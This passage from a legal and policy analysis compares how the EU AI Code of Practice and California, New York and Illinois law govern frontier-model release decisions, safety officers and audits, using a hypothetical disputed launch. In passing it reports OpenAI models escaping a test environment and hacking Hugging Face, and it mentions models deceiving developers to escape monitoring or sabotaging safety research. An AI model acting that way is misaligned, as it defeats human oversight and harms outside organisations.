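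| Internal audit | Reports directly to the overseers | Organisationally independent of the executives, and follows industry best practice | An audit function "or equivalent", with "appropriate" activities |
| General standards as an alternative | No | Yes | No |
| Assessment of the Framework | Goes to the supervisory function | Goes to the supervisory function or another independent body within five business days | No deadline for giving it to the supervisory function |
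| Risk culture | Encouraged | Required | Required |

The final text is stricter than the March draft in one important way, because a company can no longer satisfy Measure 8.1 simply by following a general standard. This change may matter less if an international standard with similar roles appears, since a recital still allows signatories to rely on international standards as far as these cover the Code's provisions. The final text keeps the separation rule introduced in the March draft and clarifies that monitoring includes conducting risk assessments. Like the March draft, it requires signatories to work on risk culture, which the December draft only encouraged.

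Most of the other changes gave companies more flexibility. The final text no longer requires an internal audit function to be independent of the executives, although the Three Lines Model treats that independence as the main reason to have one. Assurance must still go to the supervisory function or an independent body, but the auditor's manager could be the chief financial officer or the chief executive.

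Successive drafts also reduced the information guaranteed to the supervisory function. The December KPIs would have given it at least all the documentation the company keeps to provide to the AI Office on request. The March draft replaced this with a deadline for handing over one assessment, and the final text dropped the deadline. The company now has to send the regulator an updated Framework within five business days, but no time limit applies to telling its own directors what prompted the update.

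In December, the drafters also wanted the Framework to explain how a company escalates decisions about proceeding with a model, including to its management body. Under the final Code, the report that a company sends to the AI Office on each model should describe how the company made the decision, but that provision doesn't mention the management body.

Protection against retaliation also changed status. In March it was a separate commitment, in which signatories promised not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks. It is now one of the seven examples under Measure 8.3. EU whistleblower law still applies, as the Code states, so workers covered by that law lose less from the change.

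The drafters also had a legal problem, so these changes don't show that industry simply got its way. Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention boards. The drafters relied partly on Recital 114, part of the Act's preamble, which gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of risk management. A recital helps to interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself, so a code that dictated reporting lines in detail would have been easier to challenge. Leaving out that detail also weakens the complaint by Meta's Joel Kaplan that the code goes beyond the Act, at least on company organisation.

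### A founder-controlled company

Suppose a Delaware company has 4,000 staff and a founder who is chief executive, sits on its board of seven and holds 55% of the shareholder votes. The other six directors come from outside the company. The company could qualify for the safe harbour by making the following appointments.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Who can remove them from the role |
|---|---|---|
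| Oversight | A safety committee of three outside directors | The board, or the founder by replacing directors |
| Ownership | The head of research and the head of product | The founder, as chief executive |
| Support and monitoring | The head of safety, now with the title of chief risk officer | The founder, as chief executive |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit, who reports to the committee | Whoever the company's own rules name |

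The model then scores 93% on the safeguard test. The chief risk officer wants to delay, but the head of product, who owns the risk, sides with the founder. Both executives report to the founder. Commitment 8 does not require the founder to get the chief risk officer's agreement, or even to inform the committee before the launch.

The chief risk officer could go to the committee anyway. The committee could question the founder and ask the full board to order a delay, which ordinary company law allows. The founder can use the 55% to replace directors who vote for a delay. But removing directors over a safety dispute takes time and would probably become public, and some founders would rather wait for another round of fixes. The committee's influence depends mostly on whether someone tells it in time.

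A founder who wanted less scrutiny could sit on the committee. The Code describes it as a committee of the management body "in its supervisory function", and a US chief executive with a board seat takes part in that function. No clause excludes executives, though an explicit exclusion like the one in the Capital Requirements Directive for the risk committees of significant banks would have settled the question. The AI Office could object that a chief executive can't oversee their own work. A recital gives that objection some support, because it requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

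The founder could also use the "suitable independent body" option by setting up a safety council. The glossary defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but it doesn't define "independent" on its own. Five professors whom the founder chose and pays might count as independent, particularly if the company can point to cases in which they disagreed with it.

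### What separating the roles achieves

If the company wants the safe harbour, the separation rule still prevents several arrangements that would suit this founder. The founder can't be the monitor because, as chief executive, they are responsible for the research and product business. The head of research can't take on safety as a second job either. The company also can't leave monitoring to a safety lead three levels down who never meets the chief executive, since the monitor has to belong to the management body in its executive function.

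These are real limits on how a chief executive may organise the company. When the same person runs both product and safety, that person may settle the disagreement over 93% without telling anyone. When different people run them, someone objects, and the founder has to overrule a senior colleague to proceed. Auditors and regulators can later ask that colleague what happened.

The rule leaves unclear who counts as responsible for core business. Some safety researchers also train models, and techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product. A chief risk officer who runs such a team may therefore be responsible for core business without selling anything. The rule also covers what the monitor is responsible for but not whom the monitor reports to, so the founder can still set the pay and career prospects of both the head of product and the chief risk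 officer. A chief risk officer with $10 million in shares that vest next year could lose them if dismissed this week.

Owners and monitors normally share a boss under the Three Lines Model, where the first and second lines are both part of management. The third line is meant to compensate by giving the board a source of information outside the chief executive's control. This makes the deletion of the March wording on independent audit more damaging than it first appears. In the example, the head of internal audit reports to the committee because the company chose that arrangement.

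The vagueness of the qualifying words is a limited problem, because the glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore test a company's choice against that purpose. A company can't justify giving a monitor only two staff and no access to test results by saying that this suits its culture. "Suitable", which governs the spread of responsibilities across the five levels, has no definition. Companies will get the benefit of the doubt on that word until the AI Office publishes guidance or takes a case.

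Commitment 8 also gives the monitor less protection than EU law gives a comparable official at a large online platform. Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, as printed in the European Union's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large platforms and search engines to have a compliance function independent of their operations. Its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body and may warn it about risks. The company must give the Commission that person's name and can't remove them without the management body's prior approval. The management body must also take an active part in risk management decisions and review the company's risk policies at least once a year.

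The Code cites this article for the term "management body" but does not include its rule. Google, Meta and Microsoft already have to follow the rule for some of their services, so it is evidently workable for companies of their kind. The Code also omits the stricter rule in banking law, under which a bank needs approval from the management body in its supervisory function before removing its head of risk management.

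Under a rule like Article 41, the founder in the example would need a board vote to dismiss the chief risk officer a week before the launch. The founder has one of the board's seven votes, but enough shareholder votes to replace the other six directors eventually. The rule would therefore protect the officer less than it would at a company with dispersed shareholders, but the outside directors would hear about the dispute before the model was released.

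## The decision to proceed and the standard it must meet

A rule can limit a release by specifying who decides on it, or by setting a standard that the decision must meet whoever makes it. Commitment 8 of the Code doesn't specify who decides, but a strict enough standard could make up for that. If the law barred the release of any model whose safeguards stop fewer than 95% of attempted misuses, a chief executive could not release a model whose safeguards stop 93%, however much power they had inside the company.

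The Code and the state laws contain no such number and leave the developer to write its own criteria. They differ in how far the developer must justify those criteria, who can dispute them and how easily the developer can change them.

### Acceptable risk under the Code

Under Commitment 4, as the European Commission published it, signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and to deciding whether to proceed based on an acceptance determination. This determination is the developer's finding on whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and it governs the model's further development and use as well as its release.

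Measure 4.1 sets out the steps:

1. For each systemic risk, the company defines tiers that describe what a model can do, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For risks outside the four that every signatory must assess, the company may use other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.
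2. The company explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It also has to justify why this method keeps the risk acceptable.
3. The company applies the criteria to the model, with a safety margin.

The 95% criterion measures the safeguards rather than the model's abilities, so it isn't a tier. It would belong to the second step, as a condition for releasing a model that has reached a dangerous cyber tier. The Code expressly requires only the tiers to be measurable, so a company could write "robust safeguards" instead of 95%, but it would then have to justify a vaguer test.

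The safety margin must allow for errors in the tests, improvements in the model after testing and users who get around the safeguards. The chief executive argues that the test is noisy, but with a safety margin, noise is a reason to run more tests or to wait. Suppose the testers tried to misuse the model 200 times and the safeguards stopped 186 attempts, or 93%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 96%, so the model may meet the 95% criterion or fall well short of it. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the company would need to stop about 196 of the 200 attempts. The chief executive could reply that the 95% figure already includes a margin, but that will be hard to defend unless the Framework explained the figure that way from the start.

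Measure 4.2 comes closest to a prohibition. A signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first make them acceptable by adding safeguards and assessing the model again. It must also withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Customer demand therefore can't justify releasing a model whose risks the chief executive has recorded as unacceptable.

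The measure does not specify who inside the company determines whether the risk is acceptable. The text of Commitment 4 allows a Framework to give that finding to the head of safety and the release decision to the chief executive, in which case a negative finding would stop the release. It also allows a Framework to give both to the chief executive, who could then release the model based on their own finding that the risk is acceptable.

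But the company's finding doesn't bind the Commission, which can conclude that the company's criteria are too weak to satisfy Article 55 of the AI Act. Two developers could set different criteria for the same danger, but each would have to defend its choice to the Commission.

The argument for letting companies plan their own precautions also applies to these criteria, because experts haven't agreed on how capable a model must be before it makes a biological attack much more likely. But the company that profits from the release is then the first to propose how much risk is too much, and the regulator has to find the faults in that proposal.

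### Explaining the decision to the AI Office

Commitment 7 requires a signatory to send the AI Office a Model Report for each model it places on the market. Measure 7.2 covers the reasons for proceeding. The company must provide:

- a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used;
- the conditions it can reasonably foresee under which this justification would no longer hold;
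- a description of how it made the decision to proceed, including whether and how independent external evaluators influenced it.

The conditions may be the most useful item for a regulator. A company might write that its safeguards are adequate as long as nobody publishes a general method of bypassing them. If somebody then publishes one, the AI Office can ask why the model is still on sale.

A candid description of the disputed release would state that the safeguards scored 93% against a criterion of 95%, that the head of safety recommended a delay, and that the chief executive disagreed. Measure 7.2 doesn't specifically require companies to report dissent, so the company might write only that senior leaders reviewed the results. That would be risky if the AI Office later asked for the records, because Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a company that answers a formal request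 with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, and the company can send it on the day of the launch without waiting for a reply. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report without delay, but the interim report must include the reasons for proceeding. Small companies may go into less detail. Measure 7.2 therefore doesn't block the release at 93%, but it gives the AI Office the company's reasoning at about the time of the launch, when an order to restrict the model could still prevent most of the harm.

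### Writing and keeping a framework under state law

SB 53 contains no rule like Measure 4.2. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include "Reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company, and "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

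Both clauses require only a description, so a company could comply by writing that the chief executive decides after reading a two-page summary of the test results, as long as it followed that procedure. The framework must also cover the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, but it doesn't have to include a threshold at which the developer would keep a model off the market.

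New York and Illinois also rely on a framework that the developer writes, though Illinois adds an outside audit.

The duty to comply gives these documents their legal force. Before 2026, a Californian company that broke its own safety policy mainly risked bad publicity. Now the breach violates SB 53, but the duty is only as strict as the company's wording. If the framework promises not to release a model whose safeguards stop fewer than 95% of attempted misuses, a release at 93% violates the act. If it promises safeguards that the company "judges adequate", the same release complies once the company judges 93% adequate. A company lawyer will usually prefer the looser promise. The Code makes such a promise harder to use in Europe because it requires measurable tiers and a justification, and a developer that uses one framework for both markets would be bound by the stricter wording in California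 too.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that violates the ban faces no civil penalty under the act.

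A large developer can't safely say nothing, because it must publish a report by the day it deploys a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. At 93%, the company must therefore summarise a disappointing result or risk a misleading report. The summary can be quite general, though, and the act allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

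A statement doesn't violate the ban if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so a company that releases a model in breach of its own framework has failed to comply even if it sincerely misunderstood the framework. Its sincerity might reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

### Breaking the framework or amending it

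The chief executive in the disputed release has two obvious ways to launch next week under SB 53: ignore the 95% criterion, or lower it to 90% first.

| | Release at 93% without changing the framework | Lower the criterion to 90%, then release |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the framework | Violation | No violation, if the company follows any amendment procedure in the framework |
| Publication by launch day | Summary of the risk assessments and their results | The same |
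| Publication within 30 days | Nothing further | The new framework and a justification for the change |
| Risk of a false statement | High if the company claims to have met its framework | Low if it gives its real reasons |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for the breach, and another $1 million for each false statement that counts as a separate violation | None |

Penalties of this size would cost the company less than an expensive delay. The company is still better off amending the framework than breaking it, because an amendment leaves the Attorney General with no violation to sue over.

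Suppose the company lowers the criterion on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday and publishes the new framework three weeks later. It would argue that SB 53 allows 30 days for publication, so a change can take effect before it is published. The Attorney General could answer that the framework a company must comply with is the same one it must publish, so an unpublished version can't excuse a breach of the published one. The Attorney General's reading seems better, partly because the act must be interpreted liberally to serve its purposes, and its main purpose is transparency. The company can avoid the dispute by publishing the change on Monday.

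The amendment is awkward for the company because anyone can compare the two public versions and see that it weakened a safety criterion in the week of a launch. The justification must not be misleading, but SB 53 sets no standard for how persuasive it must be, so stating that a competitor has released a similar model would probably be enough.

Amending the framework also weakens the head of safety's legal position. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General or a superior about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act. A release in breach of the 95% criterion is such a violation. Once the company has lowered the criterion, the head of safety can no longer rely on that breach and, to be protected, must have reasonable cause to believe that the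 company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. A shortfall of two percentage points might not meet that test.

A company can make its framework harder to amend. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company revisits and updates it. If that description includes a board vote or two weeks' notice, a chief executive who skips the step violates the act. A legislature could achieve more by providing that a weaker criterion applies only to models whose testing starts after the company has published it. The company would still set its own standard, but it could no longer weaken the standard for a model after seeing that model's test results.

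Under the Code, the company would have to send the AI Office the new Framework with a changelog explaining what changed and why. It would also have to show that risks remain acceptable under a 90% criterion, and a rival's launch is not evidence of that. The Commission could treat the amendment as a failure to mitigate systemic risk, which carries much larger fines than those under California law. The chief executive could still release the model before any dispute over the amendment is resolved.

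### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, had committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic amended that commitment in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 came into force. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

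If the policy was part of Anthropic's framework under SB 53, dropping the pledge to pause was almost certainly a material modification. Anthropic would then have had 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It published the new policy with an explanation, so it would have had little more to do. SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to make the pledge, to get anyone's consent before dropping it, or to replace it with something equally strict.

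The Responsible Scaling Policy may not have been part of the framework. In December 2025 Anthropic separately published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, and it described the policy as voluntary. If the pledge appeared only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic could have broken it without violating the duty to comply with its framework. The ban on misleading statements would still have applied, because it covers everything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore keep its most demanding promises out of its legally binding framework, as long as it is honest about both documents.

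A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped while less careful developers continued, the most capable models might come from companies with weaker safeguards, and the public might be no safer. But every developer with a close rival can make the same argument, and so can the chief executive in the disputed release. A commitment with this exception stops binding the developer under competitive pressure, which is also when a chief executive is most likely to want to overrule the head of safety.

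Anthropic has also signed the Code, and Measure 4.2 makes no exception for companies that are not ahead of their competitors. Anthropic therefore may not proceed with a model covered by the Code if it determines that the systemic risks are unacceptable, whatever its competitors do. This keeps part of the old pledge in a form that a regulator can examine, though Anthropic writes the criteria for deciding which risks are unacceptable.

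### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company accused of breaking its framework can also argue that its accusers have misread the framework. OpenAI did so in February 2026, in the first prominent dispute over compliance with SB 53.

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, described AI-powered coding as one of the industry's most closely watched races, so a delay would have been expensive. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, this was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber evaluations. OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had High capability, so it applied the associated safeguards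 against misuse as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this wasn't enough because a High rating in cybersecurity also required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

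OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It had set out this interpretation in the system card. Its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

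The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI handled the two uncertainties differently. It treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule that out. For long-range autonomy, it admitted that it had no definitive test but accepted indirect tests as sufficient reason to leave the safeguards off. The evidence differed, since the model passed the cyber thresholds and, by OpenAI's account, didn't show long-range autonomy. But in the system card, OpenAI also credits the model with "proficiency in autonomous operations" in the cyber evaluations. That makes a precautionary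 approach harder to dismiss, though it doesn't prove that the model could work alone for days.

If the case went to court, OpenAI's good faith wouldn't be a complete defence, because the exception in SB 53 covers only statements. The court would have to decide what the framework required, and the act doesn't specify whose interpretation should prevail. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and the Attorney General could argue for similar treatment of a safety framework. Otherwise, a developer could write a vague rule and then use its vagueness as a defence for breaking it.

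Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company change its plan as needed. If he is right about the law, OpenAI could have added the condition about autonomy to its framework on 4 February and released the same model with the same safeguards a day later. The dispute is therefore about the order in which OpenAI did things, and SB 53 would not have made the model any safer. The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating.

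The developer also decides whether a model has reached a threshold. In July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of them seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability. According to Calvin, the framework requires further safeguards at that level before development can continue. A threshold that stops development could constrain a chief executive more than any release criterion, but only if someone in the company is willing to say that a model has crossed it.

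### The bans that legislators dropped

Legislators in both California and New York passed bills that imposed a standard set from outside the company before they settled for frameworks that developers write themselves. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred a developer from releasing one of the largest models, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

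New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, similarly banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in one of several listed ways, such as through weapons of mass destruction. The March 2026 amendment removed the ban.

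Both bans would have left the release decision with the chief executive but limited it, because a court could have found the risk unreasonable even if the company had followed its own framework perfectly.

"Unreasonable" is a familiar word in negligence law. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. A court might not apply the formula literally to an AI statute, but it shows how an outside standard could change the answer.

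Suppose again that delaying the disputed release would cost the company $50 million, and that the better safeguards it allowed would lower the probability of a $10 billion cyberattack by one percentage point. The delay would avoid an expected loss of 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, which is more than it would cost, so releasing the model now is unreasonable. The company reached the opposite conclusion because it counted only the $10 million in damage to its own reputation that it expected a delay to prevent. Most of the $100 million would fall on the hospitals, banks and other businesses that the attack hit. An outside standard requires the company to count those losses, which a framework it writes for itself may leave out.

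The main objection to such a ban is that a release's legality can depend on small differences in the probability of a catastrophe, which no existing test can measure. In the example, if better safeguards would lower the probability by 0.4 percentage points instead of one, the avoided loss is $40 million and the release becomes reasonable. A chief executive couldn't be sure in advance whether a release was legal, and an Attorney General would struggle to prove it illegal before any harm occurred. After a disaster, a court might too easily conclude that the risk had been unreasonable. The bans would probably have stopped few releases directly. Their effect would have come from general counsels warning chief executives not to launch over a written objection from the head of safety.

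Newsom accepted that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors". But he objected that SB 1047 did not rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in the California State Assembly analysis. SB 53, the narrower successor, focuses on transparency. Its opening findings state that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but its operative sections don't make this a duty. The Attorney General can therefore penalise a developer under SB 53 for breaking its framework but not for writing a careless one.

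### Older law as a source of standards

SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place, and some of those laws set standards that the developer doesn't write. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", to support the claim that the company's assurances about safe testing misled the public.

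The nuisance claim resembles the test that the legislatures dropped. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. A court that accepted this argument would be weighing the risk itself, regardless of what OpenAI's framework allowed. The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach SB 53's maximum for a single violation. It is also asking for an injunction, which could change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for money.

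OpenAI told CBS News that the California attorney general's suit over the Hugging Face hack seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

SB 53 was a poor fit for the attack in some respects. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI has since called for the act to be changed to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would replace one of the developer's choices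 with a fixed duty, but developers would still choose the level of risk at which they stop a release.

A group of advocacy organisations wants a court to go much further and halt AI development at five companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), argues that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX have no realistic plan to prevent continued harm from their systems. An order to halt development would take the decision to proceed away from the companies' chief executives. The plaintiffs face a difficult case because private parties who sue under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property, and a judge may hesitate to set policy for a whole industry under a general business statute.

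## The named senior officer

When a court hears a case about an unsafe model, it may be hard to establish who inside the company was supposed to apply the safety framework. A legislature can settle this in advance by requiring the company to designate a responsible person or position, here called a named role. The power that comes with this role varies widely.

### Contacts, compliance officers and decision-makers

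A contact receives the regulator's questions and finds someone to answer them, so the job can go to a junior lawyer with no experience of safety testing. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies with no office in the country to appoint a domestic representative, who mainly does this kind of work. The EU's AI Act also generally requires developers of general-purpose models from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The EU representative has some leverage, because they must resign and tell the AI Office why if they have reason to think the developer is breaking the Act.

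A compliance officer's job is to make sure the company follows a set of rules. They can train staff, check records and warn the chief executive, who can ignore the warning. The Code's monitoring executive is a compliance officer in this sense. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, including companies that offer AI services online, to designate someone responsible for network security, though not specifically for the severe risks of AI models.

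A decision-maker has the right to make the decision. Neither the Code nor any of the three state laws creates such a role, but EU medicines law does. A "qualified person", who must have a relevant degree and practical experience, has to certify each batch of a medicine before the manufacturer can release it for sale. If the manufacturer replaces that person unexpectedly, it must tell the regulator immediately.

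In the disputed release, someone who is only a contact might first hear of the 93% result when the Attorney General writes to ask about it. A head of safety who is the compliance officer could warn that the launch would break the framework. A head of safety who is the decision-maker could block the launch by refusing to sign, at least until the chief executive replaced them with someone willing to sign.

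### New York's deleted clause

New York's legislature passed a requirement for a compliance officer and then removed it. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a large developer to implement a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The fifth and last part of the definition of a protocol required the document to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". A document that designated nobody would not have counted as a protocol, so a developer that relied on one would have violated the act and risked a penalty of up to $10 million.

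The officer would presumably have had to ensure compliance with the whole act, including its ban on deployments that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the disputed release, the officer could therefore have told the chief executive that the launch might be illegal as well as unwise. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction.

The clause had gaps. The act did not require the company to give the officer any staff, information or say in the model's release, and it did not protect the officer from dismissal. "Senior personnel" could include the chief executive, who would then have been responsible for checking their own decisions. The public might not have learned the officer's name, because companies could redact the published protocol to protect employees' privacy, though the Attorney General could ask for a nearly complete copy.

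Some summaries of the signed act list provisions it did not contain. The National Law Review article *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), for example, lists annual independent audits and whistleblower protection, neither of which is in the signed text.

The March 2026 amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer's framework to describe in detail how the company handles "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", the same wording as in SB 53. A company can satisfy this requirement by describing a committee or a chain of approvals, without making any senior person responsible for compliance.

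New York does still require a large developer to name three contacts. It must list them in a disclosure statement filed with the new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The main contact must be responsible for receiving the government's inquiries about the act. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, but not the contacts' details. A company that fails to file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

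The statement must also list owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns an interest of 5% or more, or did so in the preceding five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The list could help the office see who can replace the board, but ownership and voting power can differ. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes with a much smaller share of its stock, so he would not appear on Meta's list unless "interest" covers votes.

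### Why New York dropped the officer

Hochul explained the rewrite in her signing message. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her objection that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She also wanted "a unified benchmark" with California. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment, saying it would reduce the patchwork of state policies and make expectations clearer for companies that operate in several states.

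Neither reason is a specific argument against naming a senior officer. The deleted clause was more specific than the words that replaced it, and a developer could easily have named an officer for New York without changing anything it did in California.

The designation clause probably disappeared because of how the two sides negotiated. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul's opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word and that legislators then bargained for additions. They won a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, stricter wording for frameworks, and the new office, but failed to win back the ban on unsafe releases or the threshold based on computing costs. The article doesn't list the designation clause among the gains or losses. SB 53 had no such clause, so a legislator would have had to argue for adding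 it, and the legislators may not have thought it worth a concession.

The office could perhaps restore the naming requirement without new legislation. The disclosure statement must contain all the information the office requires, so the office could ask who is responsible for carrying out the framework. It would then have someone to question, but that person would not gain any authority inside the company.

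### The Illinois audit

Illinois adopted New York's disclosure statement, with the same contacts and ownership thresholds, but requires companies to renew it every year instead of every two. It also added the annual audit that starts in 2028. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check the developer's compliance with the section on frameworks, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor therefore has to examine the developer's conduct as well as its documents.

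The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. But the act doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor that criticises it. Nor does it expressly stop the developer from buying other services from the same firm, though a large contract might count as a financial interest. US law on the financial audits of listed companies is stricter. It bans auditors from selling many other services to the client and requires the lead partner to rotate off the audit after five years.

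The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are sensible for documents that could help someone steal a model, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to defend a critical finding.

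The lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results. The report has to include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section;
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation;
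- the people who carried out the audit, their methods, the kind of information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact trade secrets and other sensitive material, as SB 53 also allows. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the same redactions apply. A developer that skips the audit faces the act's usual penalties. The White House Accord has no penalty for a signatory that fails to hire its outside auditor.

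Suppose the disputed release happens in March 2028 and the auditor arrives that autumn. The auditor would find that the company had released the model at 93% under a framework that required 95%, and would have to decide whether the deviation was material. If it was, the auditor would have to set out the rationale for it in the report, so the chief executive's argument about a noisy test could be made public, months after the model went on sale. The act sets no deadline for the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

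### Does Illinois require a named officer?

Illinois requires an auditor to assess the designation of senior personnel, but no clause of its act orders a developer to designate any.

| | New York, signed December 2025 | New York, amended March 2026 | Illinois, signed July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior person responsible for compliance | Required | Not required | Not expressly required, but an auditor assesses the designation |
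| Contacts for the regulator | None | Three | Three |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for designating no senior person | $10 million for a first violation | None | Probably none |

The version of the bill that left the Senate, which the Illinois General Assembly also publishes, has the same audit clause as the final text, so the gap was not a drafting slip in the bill's final days. According to LegiScan, the Senate adopted four amendments and passed the bill 52 to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0. LegiScan lists no House amendments.

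The wording probably comes from SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which had a nearly identical audit clause. SB 1047 also required developers to designate the senior personnel the clause referred to. Illinois seems to have copied the instruction to the auditor but not that requirement.

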